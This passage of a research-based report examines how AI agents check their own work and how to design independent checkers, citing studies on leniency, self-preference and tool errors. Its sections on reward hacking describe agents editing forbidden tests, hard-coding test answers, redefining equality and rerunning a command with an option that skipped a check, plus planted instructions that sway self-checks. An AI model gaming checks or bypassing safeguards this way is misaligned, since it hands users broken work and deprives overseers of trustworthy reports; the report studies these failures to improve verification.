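Training probably explains much of this. Ordinary chat models are typically trained on polished example answers, more than half of which contain no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Example answers from reasoning models contain dozens of such words. When Tsui trained a small model further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%.

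Tsui planted most of the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't measure how often self-checks miss errors in practice. Tsui also showed models errors that they had made themselves and not corrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They could have caught at least that share the first time, but the low rate suggests that many natural errors do come from a lack of knowledge.

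Reasoning models, which write out and revise their thinking before they answer, showed little or no blind spot. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Khullar and colleagues that more reasoning doesn't cure leniency, because the two experiments measured different things. The models Tsui tested could correct an error while they were still writing, whereas those Khullar and colleagues tested judged finished work. A reasoning model may well correct many slips as it writes and still be too lenient when it judges the result.

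The word "Wait" might make the catering firm's agent redo its date arithmetic, which was already right. It would help with the notice period only if it led the agent to open the contract again. "Reopen each contract and copy out the notice clause" is a much better instruction than "check your work" because it names a step that the agent can do and that is needed to catch the error.

### What became of self-preference

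An older explanation for lenient self-checks is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models did this when judging summaries, and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own writing.

Later work found that self-preference is smaller than first measured, but did not rule it out. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out that a model tends to answer wrongly on questions it finds hard, and may also be a poor judge of anyone's answers to them. They repeated four earlier studies, replacing the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often voted for that answer too. This kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically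 significant.

The remaining bias can still matter. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that judges favour their own output even when they apply a list of specific criteria, and favour it more when they recognise it as their own.

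Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found almost the reverse. Ten models rated sets of ready-made story ideas that they or other models had picked from a list, so that no model could recognise its own style. Without labels, the models showed no self-preference after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge. But labelling a set "your own selection" rather than "another language model" raised ratings by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made the selection. Labels can therefore influence a judge, contrary to what the patches suggested. A likely reason for the difference is that story ideas have no right ranking, while an insecure patch gives the judge firmer evidence.

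Self-preference is now the smaller concern for someone designing a self-check, because it affects comparisons between rival answers, and the office manager's agent has only one table to judge.

### False input that reaches the self-check too

When an agent checks its own work, it also reads anything false or hostile that a tool has brought into the conversation. Suppose the packaging contract is a poor scan, and the program that converts it to text turns "90" into "30". The agent copies the 30 accurately. Even if it reopens the contract during its self-check, it sees 30 again because it gets the same faulty text.

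Agents notice such errors much less often than they notice a broken tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which researchers interfered with the tools of six models. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the usual format, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Telling the agents to check the result after every tool use didn't eliminate the difference in detection between error messages and wrong values.

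*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces invented answers to the moment when an agent first accepts faulty data without noticing the problem. The agent then treats the false value as a fact about the task. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the store with the highest revenue and gets a believable amount attached to the wrong store. The agent could check that the amount is positive and within a normal range and still miss the error. Using more tools may not help either, because the agent may repeat the same calculation or go back to the same unreliable source.

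Planted instructions pose a similar problem, except that an attacker can write them to influence the check as well. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models had to verify, before responding, that their answer didn't adopt any planted preference or instruction. The check helped some models considerably. It made no difference for one model, and 75% of that model's answers still showed the attacker's influence. For Claude Sonnet 4, the share rose from 70% to 80%, possibly because the extra step led the model to reread the planted text and reaffirm it.

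A developer can't tell in advance which of these results to expect from a given model, so a self-check is a poor defence against prompt injection, even though it occasionally works.

### When passing the check ends the task

An agent that must pass a check before it can finish has a reason to pass it by any available means. Sion and April point out that far more programs pass a given set of tests than meet the specification, because the tests try only a small sample of possible inputs. If the agent stops as soon as the tests pass, nothing steers it toward a program that meets the specification.

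Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, exposed cheating with tasks that no agent could pass fairly. They altered the tests in programming exercises to contradict the written description. The description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test required it to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the description, so every pass meant that an agent had cheated.

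GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but on only 2.9% in a comparable set of short puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, even though their instructions forbade it. Others added a special case for the exact input the test used, or redefined "equal" so that every comparison returned true.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on GPT-5's cheating rate |
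|---|---|
| Strict instruction to stop and explain if a test is wrong (puzzles) | 92% to 1% |
| Similar instruction (software projects) | 66% to 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a person (software projects) | 54% to 9% |

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. The option to hand over a task reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in GPT-5. We can't use these rates to estimate how often current agents cheat in daily work, because the models all date from 2025 and real tests seldom contradict the description so directly. The results do show that a pass can mean very little if the agent can access the test.

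*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that were correct but incomplete. It gave agents 30 larger programming tasks, from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could see and run tests for each feature separately. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination, as the specification required.

Nearly all agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code the gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but the gap grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile, which describes the bad cases rather than the typical one, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably help. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines that were essentially a table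 of the test inputs and their answers.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of "reward hacking", in which an agent satisfies the test but not its purpose. That is fair for the fake compiler. But an agent may also build features that work separately and fail together simply because the job is difficult. In both cases, the user gets a broken program that passed all its tests.

The tests in these experiments came from outside the agent. In a self-check, the agent often decides what counts as passing, which makes an empty pass even easier. When it can't decide that, it may bypass the check. Anthropic describes a case where an agent's deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check.

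If the office manager tells the agent not to hand over the table until it has verified every row, the quickest way to comply is to write "verified" next to every row. She would do better to allow "could not verify" as an answer. Like the option to hand a task to a person, this gives the agent an acceptable way to finish, and she can see which contracts to open.

### Measuring a self-check on the agent's real errors

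A developer can measure how many errors an agent's self-check misses, and how many of those it misses because it runs in the same conversation that produced the proposal. To do this, the developer collects errors the agent actually made and has the same model judge each one twice, once in the original conversation and once in a fresh context (a new session without that conversation).

The errors should come from a random sample of the agent's past proposals, which a person compares with the source (for the catering firm, the original contracts). Errors found through complaints are easier to collect, but they include only those that somebody noticed, so they may make the self-check look better or worse than it is. Errors that the developer invents are less suitable, because a model's leniency toward its own work largely disappears when it checks work it didn't do.

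If 10% of rows are wrong, the developer has to open about 400 contracts to find 40 errors, which takes more than 33 hours at five minutes per contract. That is reasonable for a company that sells the agent, but probably too much for a single caterer. The sample should also include correct proposals so the developer can measure the false-alarm rate.

To test a proposal in its original context, the developer restores the saved conversation to the point just before the self-check and asks the usual question. To test it in a fresh context, the developer starts a new session with the same request, proposal and documents, then asks the same question. If the new session also received stricter instructions or an extra document, the developer couldn't tell which change had caused a different verdict. Each judgement needs repeating a few times because a model's verdicts vary between runs.

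*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer found with the share of its objections that were justified. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1% and those in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

That is a reason not to expect too much from a fresh context, but the comparison has weaknesses. Only the reviewer in the original session could see the user's request, so two things changed at once. The errors were planted, which may have hidden the model's leniency toward its own work. Song also had to discard one run in the original session because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Anyone who repeats the exercise should keep the model's raw replies.

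Suppose the developer of the catering firm's agent gets these results for 40 wrong rows:

| | Fresh context catches it | Fresh context misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place catches it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| In place misses it | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 18 | 22 | 40 |

The self-check misses 75% of errors when run in the agent's original context and 55% in a fresh one. The comparison depends on the 12 rows where the two verdicts differ, and the fresh-context check was right on 10 of them. If the context made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

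The developer should check how many correct rows the fresh context rejects before concluding that it has better judgement. If the fresh context rejects 4 out of 40 and the self-check in place rejects 3, the fresh context is better at telling right from wrong. If the fresh context rejects 14, it may just be stricter, and a stricter self-check might have done as well.

Half of the errors escaped both times, including when the same model checked the same documents in a new session. The developer should read those 20 rows individually against the original contracts to see whether the model misread a clause twice, relied on a faulty scan or never considered the point.

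## Choosing how separate the checker should be

In the developer's test, even a check in a fresh context missed half of the 40 wrong rows. In a fresh context, the checker doesn't see the agent's conversation, but the same model may misread the same clause again, and the agent may still decide whether the check happens.

A developer can separate a checker from an agent in four ways. The checker's context is separate if it doesn't see the agent's conversation, notes or reasoning. Its model is separate if it and the agent run on different models, whether from the same company or not. Its control is separate if something other than the agent starts, instructs and stops it. Its reward is separate if neither its training nor its instructions favour approval. A checker told to "help get this table out by noon" doesn't have a separate reward, even if it runs on a very different model, because that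 instruction favours approval.

### Independence in software engineering

Engineers who test critical software have long made similar distinctions. IEEE (2005), a professional body for engineers, defined three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of its Standard 1012. Technical independence means the people who check the software took no part in developing it and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means the developers don't control the budget for checking, so they can't cut the check short by spending the money elsewhere. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.

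Sion and April adapt all three kinds of independence to AI agents. Technical independence becomes separation of context and model, and managerial independence becomes separation of control. They replace financial independence with "incentive independence", because a checker rewarded for getting work approved has the same incentive as the agent.

An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, an early-1990s review of Space Shuttle software, describes a NASA safety office that was managerially independent because it reported to the director of its space centre and not to the Shuttle program. However, the program it was checking provided part of its funding. Similarly, a developer could pay for another company's model to act as the checker, but the agent might still be able to skip the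 check.

Separation also has drawbacks. The US Air Force told the committee that the farther a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to arrive. An AI checker can respond in minutes, but it lacks information the agent found while working, such as an email in which a supplier agreed to shorter notice. The IEEE standard therefore ties the degree of independence to the stakes. Full independence of all three kinds is generally for software whose failure could kill people or cause major losses, so a caterer's contract table doesn't need that much.

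### Five principles and the reasons for them

Sion and April propose five principles for keeping an agent and its checker separate. They wrote the principles for software, but most also apply to other proposals.

The agent's own tests and reports are never enough evidence on their own, because they may repeat the agent's misreading of the task, and they cover only the cases it thought of.

*Withheld tests.* The checker doesn't show the agent its tests, because the agent could then satisfy them without fixing the underlying problem. When a test fails, the checker returns a counterexample: the input, what the program did and the requirement it broke. The catering firm's checker could tell the agent that the packaging row contradicts the contract, but it shouldn't reveal which rows it will sample next.

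*Specification before code.* The checker writes its first tests from the specification alone, and nobody may change them once it has seen the program, so the program can't influence what those tests expect. Experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues support this, since models found fewer faults when they were shown the faulty program. For the packaging contract, the checker would read the notice clause and write down "90 days" before seeing the agent's figure of 30. The checker can still misread the specification.

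The checker should demonstrate each error it finds and leave the agent to correct it. If the checker rewrites the work, it becomes a second author with the same incentives as the first, and someone would then have to check its version.

*Stated uncertainty.* The checker reports whether it verified each requirement fully, partly or not at all, or found a violation, and a person makes the decision. Sion and April reject a single trust score because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. An office manager who reads "190 rows verified, 10 scans illegible" knows which contracts to open, which she could not learn from a score of 95%.

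They also suggest that, before the agent starts, a person approve a list of what the checker must show. The catering firm's list might require a quoted clause for every notice period and delivery method.

UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, turns similar rules into a routine. A reviewer in a new session gets a record of the change and the criteria for accepting it, but not the agent's diagnosis of the problem. The reviewer can read the files but not edit them. It numbers its findings and marks each one as a blocker, an improvement or a minor point. The agent must respond to every finding exactly once and may push back with evidence. If the two still disagree about a blocker after a fixed number of rounds, a person decides.

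### A fresh context against the agent's own tests

Sion and April tested only part of their framework, the effects of a fresh context, a different model and the order in which the checker sees things. They used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each program and a set of tests for it. A checker in a fresh context then wrote another set, and the researchers ran both sets on versions of the services that each contained one seeded (deliberately planted) fault. All 46 faults were subtle enough to pass a basic set of tests that the agent could see. They repeated the procedure five times per service.

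| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and program together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then the program | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, specification first and then the program | 85.1% |

Sion and April had registered two comparisons in advance. The first compared the agent's own tests with those of a fresh checker, which was the same model working from the specification first and then the program. The second compared the fresh checker with GPT-5.5. The fresh checker's tests did better than the agent's on 11 faults, worse on 1 and equally well on 34. If the two sets of tests were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

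In one example, a code stops a repeated payment request from charging the customer twice. The code has to be tied to the user, not to one login session. The agent got this right every time but never tested it, so a planted fault that tied the code to the session passed all the agent's tests. The fresh checker sometimes caught the fault.

The result supports a fresh context, but only indirectly. The agent's programs were all correct, so the experiment measured how thorough the tests were, not whether a checker catches an agent's real mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from extra work, because the fresh checker had a second pass in which the researchers showed it up to six altered programs that its tests had missed. On the equipment loans service, where the agent's own tests already caught 14 of 15 faults, the fresh context made no difference.

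The table also doesn't settle whether a checker should see the specification first. The checker that saw the program from the start did slightly better than the one that never saw it, perhaps because a correct program couldn't mislead it. However, only the same-model checkers that began with the specification alone raised any of the five points that Sion and April had deliberately left open in the documents service.

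GPT-5.5, the checker from another company, did worse than the fresh Claude checker on 13 faults and better on none. It also used little more than half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). With only one pair of models to compare, nobody can tell whether its worse results came from the company, the model's ability or the effort.

Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the checkers' tests raised false alarms by requiring something that a correct program didn't do, often on a point that the specification left open. But if a program must pass every test, one wrong test is enough to block it. Under that rule, the two-pass Claude checker would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

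The count was originally 14 of 15, because the software that ran the tests couldn't handle one common format and recorded those tests as failures. This defect accounted for 282 of 323 apparently invalid tests. In one run, the agent had objected that the failures came from how the software called the tests. That is a good reason to let an agent dispute a finding, as the UT Austin routine does.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

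Song asked whether a second model finds errors that the first one misses. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each piece contained five planted errors. Song compared ten ways of reviewing them and ran each one three times on every piece, 900 sessions in total. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

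Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so there seems to be a strong case for mixing models.

But GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in a single review, as many as Claude found in two. When Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the advantage was smaller. The pair found 82 of the 145 errors and GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could be chance. So the mixed pair may have done well mainly because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer of this material. Gemini 2.5 Flash was as independent of Claude as GPT-5.4 was, yet it scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

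Song had to exclude the self-review run described in the previous section, whose findings matched a script. Song also had to exclude 14 sessions with outside models that had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, which the original scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing. Because of one of these failures, the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews leaves out a piece of work and covers 145 errors. Song calls the remaining same-model records unverified because there is no raw output to support them.

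The headline figure of 56.7% also comes from a good run. Claude found 56 errors in its first run but only 37 and 29 in the others. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%, so every mixed pair found more than any pair of Claude reviews.

### Verification within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested far more models on much simpler work. It used 37 open models and nine sets of questions, from logic puzzles and mathematics to general knowledge. A solver model answered each question, and a verifier model judged whether the answer was right. The verifier could be the solver itself, another model from the same family (models from one developer or built on one base), or a model from a different family.

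The researchers wanted to know how much a solver would improve if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. They call this the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the example from the first section, 180 of the catering firm's 200 recommendations (90%) were good. The checker passed 171 good ones and 5 bad ones, so 97.2% of those it passed were good, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. A checker that passed everything would be right about 90% of the recommendations but have no gain, so its accuracy alone would make it look better than it is.

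Gains were generally largest when the verifier came from another family, smaller within a family and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions to the same problems resembled the solver's. Training a model to reason at length made it better at judging other families' answers but reduced the gain from judging its own. Lu and colleagues think the gain shrinks because such models already check their work as they answer. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, while models from two older families did so in 1–2%.

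This is the best evidence here for using an unrelated model, but some of the apparent benefit may come from the checker being stronger than the solver. The gain can't exceed the share of answers that the solver gets wrong. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker models. Those answers leave more room for improvement than its own and may contain more obvious errors. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they judged short answers, not an agent's work.

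### Why the experiments disagree

A test in which two models swapped roles shows how much ability can matter. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 contest problems, then review their own drafts and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, couldn't run anything, and had to submit a final program.

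| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts correct before review | Programs correct after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Using a different model is not enough by itself. Mixed pairings helped when the stronger writer revised the weaker one's drafts, but made the drafts worse when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.5 also repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, close to Claude's 26, so a second attempt by the same model accounted for much of the benefit.

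The damage is also partly due to the job the reviewer was given. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues note that their instructions never asked the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed changing. If GPT-5.5 had only reported suspected errors, the 13 working drafts would have stayed unchanged until somebody checked its reports. This supports having the reviewer verify without repairing, although the researchers didn't test a reviewer that only reports.

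The experiments also used different kinds of error. Sion and April and Song planted errors, while Lu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues used errors the models had made themselves. Planted errors don't come from the model's own misunderstanding, so experiments that use them may understate how much an unrelated model helps.

The best choice of checker also depends on the type of work. In Song's data, Claude in a fresh session reviewed code better than the outside models did, but every outside model beat it on tutorials. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. An outside model can also make factual errors of its own. About 9% of the false alarms from Song's outside reviewers seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, typically when it claimed that a real tool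 or feature didn't exist.

What the checker could see and do probably explains much of the rest. Lu and colleagues asked verifiers to judge by reading, so a verifier's preference for familiar reasoning could affect the result directly. Sion and April's checkers wrote tests, which a computer ran. Once a test runs, it passes or fails regardless of how plausible the program looked to the model that wrote the test.

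*VeriHarness* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why a model can catch its own errors. Checking one claim is a narrower job than producing the whole answer, and it can lead the model to look up a source it skipped the first time. The model can also compare several attempts that disagree or follow a checklist drawn from past failures.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers added a critic, a separate model in a fresh context, to seven coding agents. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less to run than six of the seven agents. It could run the agent's program and try its own tests, but it couldn't edit anything. It returned its findings for the agent to act on. Depending on the design, this raised the agents' average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on a set of command-line tasks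 and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on repairs to real software.

So a cheap model helped even agents that were probably stronger. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern for finding dates in a log file, tested it and declared the work finished. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. Finding that example takes less skill than writing the whole program, and the agent could confirm the failure for itself.

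A separate critic also compared well with more self-checking. Rejecting the agent's finished work and telling it to continue improved results by up to 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two sets of tasks, but raised the total cost by roughly half to three-quarters. The critic and the agent's revisions together added 13–25% to the cost on the command-line tasks and no more than 4% on the repairs.

### What to show the checker

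A developer could give the checker the proposal alone, the request and the proposal, or the agent's reasoning as well.

A checker that sees only the proposal can't tell whether the agent did what the user asked. It would miss most cases of overeagerness, because deleting a branch or cancelling a contract may look reasonable to anyone who hasn't read the request. It also couldn't notice that the table covers 199 suppliers when the office manager asked about 200. Song found little evidence that a checker examines the work more closely when it doesn't also have to compare it with the request. Hiding the request changed the outside reviewers' F1 scores by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, from the strongest reviewer to the weakest. Song didn't test whether these changes were more than chance, and two of them shifted noticeably when failed sessions were counted as reviews that found nothing.

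The request is usually short, so adding it gives the checker little more to read. Deciding whether to add the agent's reasoning is harder. The reasoning can show the checker where a number came from. In the aquarium task described earlier, for example, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, which the final answer alone might not reveal. But the reasoning is also an argument for the agent's conclusion, and it may contain the same planted instructions that misled the agent.

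Zhang and colleagues compared these options. Some critics saw the task and the agent's changes, and others also saw the full record of the agent's work. Within each group, some critics decided what to check from the task alone, while others also used the agent's assumptions and claims.

| What the critic saw | Basis for its checks | Gain on command-line tasks (points) | Gain on software repairs (points) |
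|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Task and agent's claims | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Task and changes | Task only | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Task, changes and full record | Task and agent's claims | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Task, changes and full record | Task only | 9.5 | 3.9 |

The full record helped on the command-line tasks but not consistently on the repairs. On a third set of tasks, 18 visual ones such as building a playable game, human raters preferred reviewed work to unreviewed work by a net 21.2 points when the critic had seen only the changes and by 13.2 when it had also seen the record. That difference nearly disappeared when the critic had to look at the finished product. Each coding benchmark had only about 30 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The effect on cost is clearer, as reading the record made the critic 29–43% more expensive on the coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues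 recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes by default.

The case for hiding the agent's verdict on its own work is stronger. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security weakness, varying only the text around each piece. Their measure of how far such cues move a model's judgements averaged 23.5% for an earlier "safe" or "vulnerable" verdict, 18.4% for a description of the author as senior or junior, and 33.2% for the wording of the task.

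These cues didn't make the models better at telling good code from bad. An alarming cue made them catch more weaknesses, but it also increased false alarms by nearly as much. A model often changed its verdict to "vulnerable" without identifying the real weakness. So a note that the agent has "verified everything" may make a checker too lenient, and a developer can't simply correct for that by telling the checker that the agent is careless.

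A compromise is to show the checker what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, but not its commentary. Some deployed checkers leave the commentary out. If the record shows that the agent never reopened the packaging contract, the checker has a reason to open it, even without the agent's opinion of the row.

### An order of priority

A developer who can't do everything at once could take the steps in this order, which puts cheap and well-supported measures first.

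1. Run the check in a fresh context. The evidence for this is firm, although the size of the benefit isn't. The experiments by Khullar and colleagues, Konstantinou and colleagues, and Sion and April all point this way, and Song's at least showed no harm.

2. Show the checker the request and the proposal, and remove the agent's verdict. Shahriar and colleagues give good grounds for removing the verdict, at least in security reviews. Whether to hide the rest of the agent's reasoning is still an open question, so a developer should try both versions on real cases.

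3. Let the checker report errors but not correct them. The evidence is moderate. Critics that could only report helped in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and reviewers that had to rewrite broke working programs in the one by Xiang and colleagues, but no experiment here compared the two arrangements on the same work.

4. Take control of the check away from the agent, and don't reward the checker for approvals. This rests on argument and on long practice in engineering, not on a measured benefit. It still belongs ahead of buying a second model, because it usually takes only a change to the software. The agent in Anthropic's example that reran a command with an option to skip the check could do so only because it controlled the command.

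5. Choose the checker for its ability on the errors that matter. Support for this is fairly good but indirect, since most of the comparisons changed the model's maker and its ability together. A general ranking of models isn't enough, because Song's best reviewer of tutorials wasn't the best reviewer of code.

6. Add a model from another company. The evidence is mixed. It is most likely to pay when the checker has to judge by reading alone and the second model is at least as able as the first. More reviews can help even without another company's model. Zhang and colleagues raised average success on the command-line tasks by a further 3.1 points with four critics instead of one, all running the same model, for about a third more in total cost.

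The catering firm can take the first four steps with the model it already uses. For the fifth, its developer can run two or three candidate checkers on the 40 wrong rows from the earlier test and a sample of correct rows, then compare how many wrong and correct rows each checker rejects.

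## Giving the checker evidence that the agent did not supply

The candidate checkers could all be independent of the agent and still have no information about the packaging contract. If a checker is given only the office manager's request and a row containing "30 days", it has to judge from general knowledge whether 30 days is plausible. It is plausible, because many contracts have a 30-day notice period.

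Suppose that two contracts lead to identical rows, but one of them really requires 30 days' notice and the other requires 90. The checker reads the same text both times, so it is equally likely to reject either row. If it rejects such rows with probability *r*, its false-alarm rate is *r* and its miss rate is 1 − *r*. A stricter checker would miss fewer errors but raise exactly as many more false alarms. A measure called Youden's *J* shows this:

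*J* = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. The checker in the first section missed 25% of bad proposals and rejected 5% of good ones, so its *J* was 0.70. For the two identical rows, *J* is 1 − (1 − *r*) − *r*, which is 0 whatever *r* is. General knowledge can help with other rows, such as one that gives a notice period of 900 days. But to catch a plausible error, the checker has to read the contract, because the two cases look different only in the contract.

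### Twenty requests without outside evidence

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured what happens when an agent gets no outside evidence about its work. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent starts a new conversation for each request and works on the code that the previous request left behind. Hidden tests grade the code after each request, but the agent never learns the result. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the tests.

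The ten models completed 51% of the chains on average, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5, but about 95% of individual requests. Much of the gap arises because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. In practice, the agents completed about 39% of chains without a failure. In the other completed chains, they broke something but repaired it by the end, usually without knowing that a test had failed.

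The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was weak evidence that the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

An undetected mistake also made the next request harder. GPT-6 Astra failed 4.3% of requests when the existing code had passed the hidden tests, and 28.5% when it contained one unnoticed failure. Difficult requests tend to come together, which explains part of the increase. The model failed 13.5% of the same requests even when it started from the developers' correct code. The rest probably came from building on a mistake. Who wrote the code hardly mattered, because the models did nearly as well on verified agent code as on human code.

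In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three ways of turning a function into a command, each of which worked alone. The next request was to make them work in combination. The model found its own earlier code in the project's history and concluded that "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". Its rewrite stopped two of the three from working alone, but all 41 tests it could see for that part of the program passed. It no longer had the previous request, which contained the evidence it needed.

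### Reviewers who judge finished code

To test whether a second agent could catch such mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta asked the same ten models to review finished work. They paired each of 109 wrong implementations per model with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations in a fresh context, without being told which model had written them.

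The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Four of the ten show the pattern:

| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
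| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

GPT-6 Astra caught far more errors than Kimi K3, but it was no better at telling wrong work from right. It also rejected more than half of the good work, which a developer who chose GPT-6 Astra on its miss rate alone would discover only later.

The OpenAI models also accepted far more of their own wrong implementations (68–82%) than of other models' (37–52%), although nothing identified the author.

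These reviewers could write and run tests, and in at least 94% of reviews they ran some that exercised the code. But the wrong implementation failed their tests and the correct one passed in only 2–13% of pairs. So running a test isn't enough to give a checker new evidence. Someone has to decide which case to try and what the right result is, and a reviewer that infers both from the code is still relying on its own interpretation of it.

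Writing the tests from the specification alone didn't solve the problem either. In a smaller experiment with four models, the developers' correct code passed these tests only 30–56% of the time. As with Sion and April's checker, one wrong test was enough to block a correct program.

The review was a hard test because the agents had already submitted this work as finished, often after their own tests had passed, so many of the easy errors were gone. Some of the code marked wrong may also have been acceptable. When Cuadron and Gupta had a model rerun doubtful failures from the main experiment, it attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures to the hidden test, usually because the test was stricter than the specification. But even if a sixth of the implementations marked wrong were acceptable, a reviewer that accepted more than 90% of all those marked wrong would still have missed most of the ones that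 were actually wrong.

The critics that Zhang and colleagues added to coding agents, described in the previous section, did better than these reviewers, but they had an easier job. They only had to find some failures that the agent could confirm, while the reviewers had to accept or reject every item.

### What one message from outside adds

Cuadron and Gupta then used the hidden tests as the checker. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that external verification had failed, without explaining why, and gave it one chance to repair its work. On average, this raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 points.

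Agents repaired far more when they also learned which tests had failed:

| Agent and setting | Repaired after "verification failed" | Repaired when told which tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3, same conversation | 29.5% | 46.8% |
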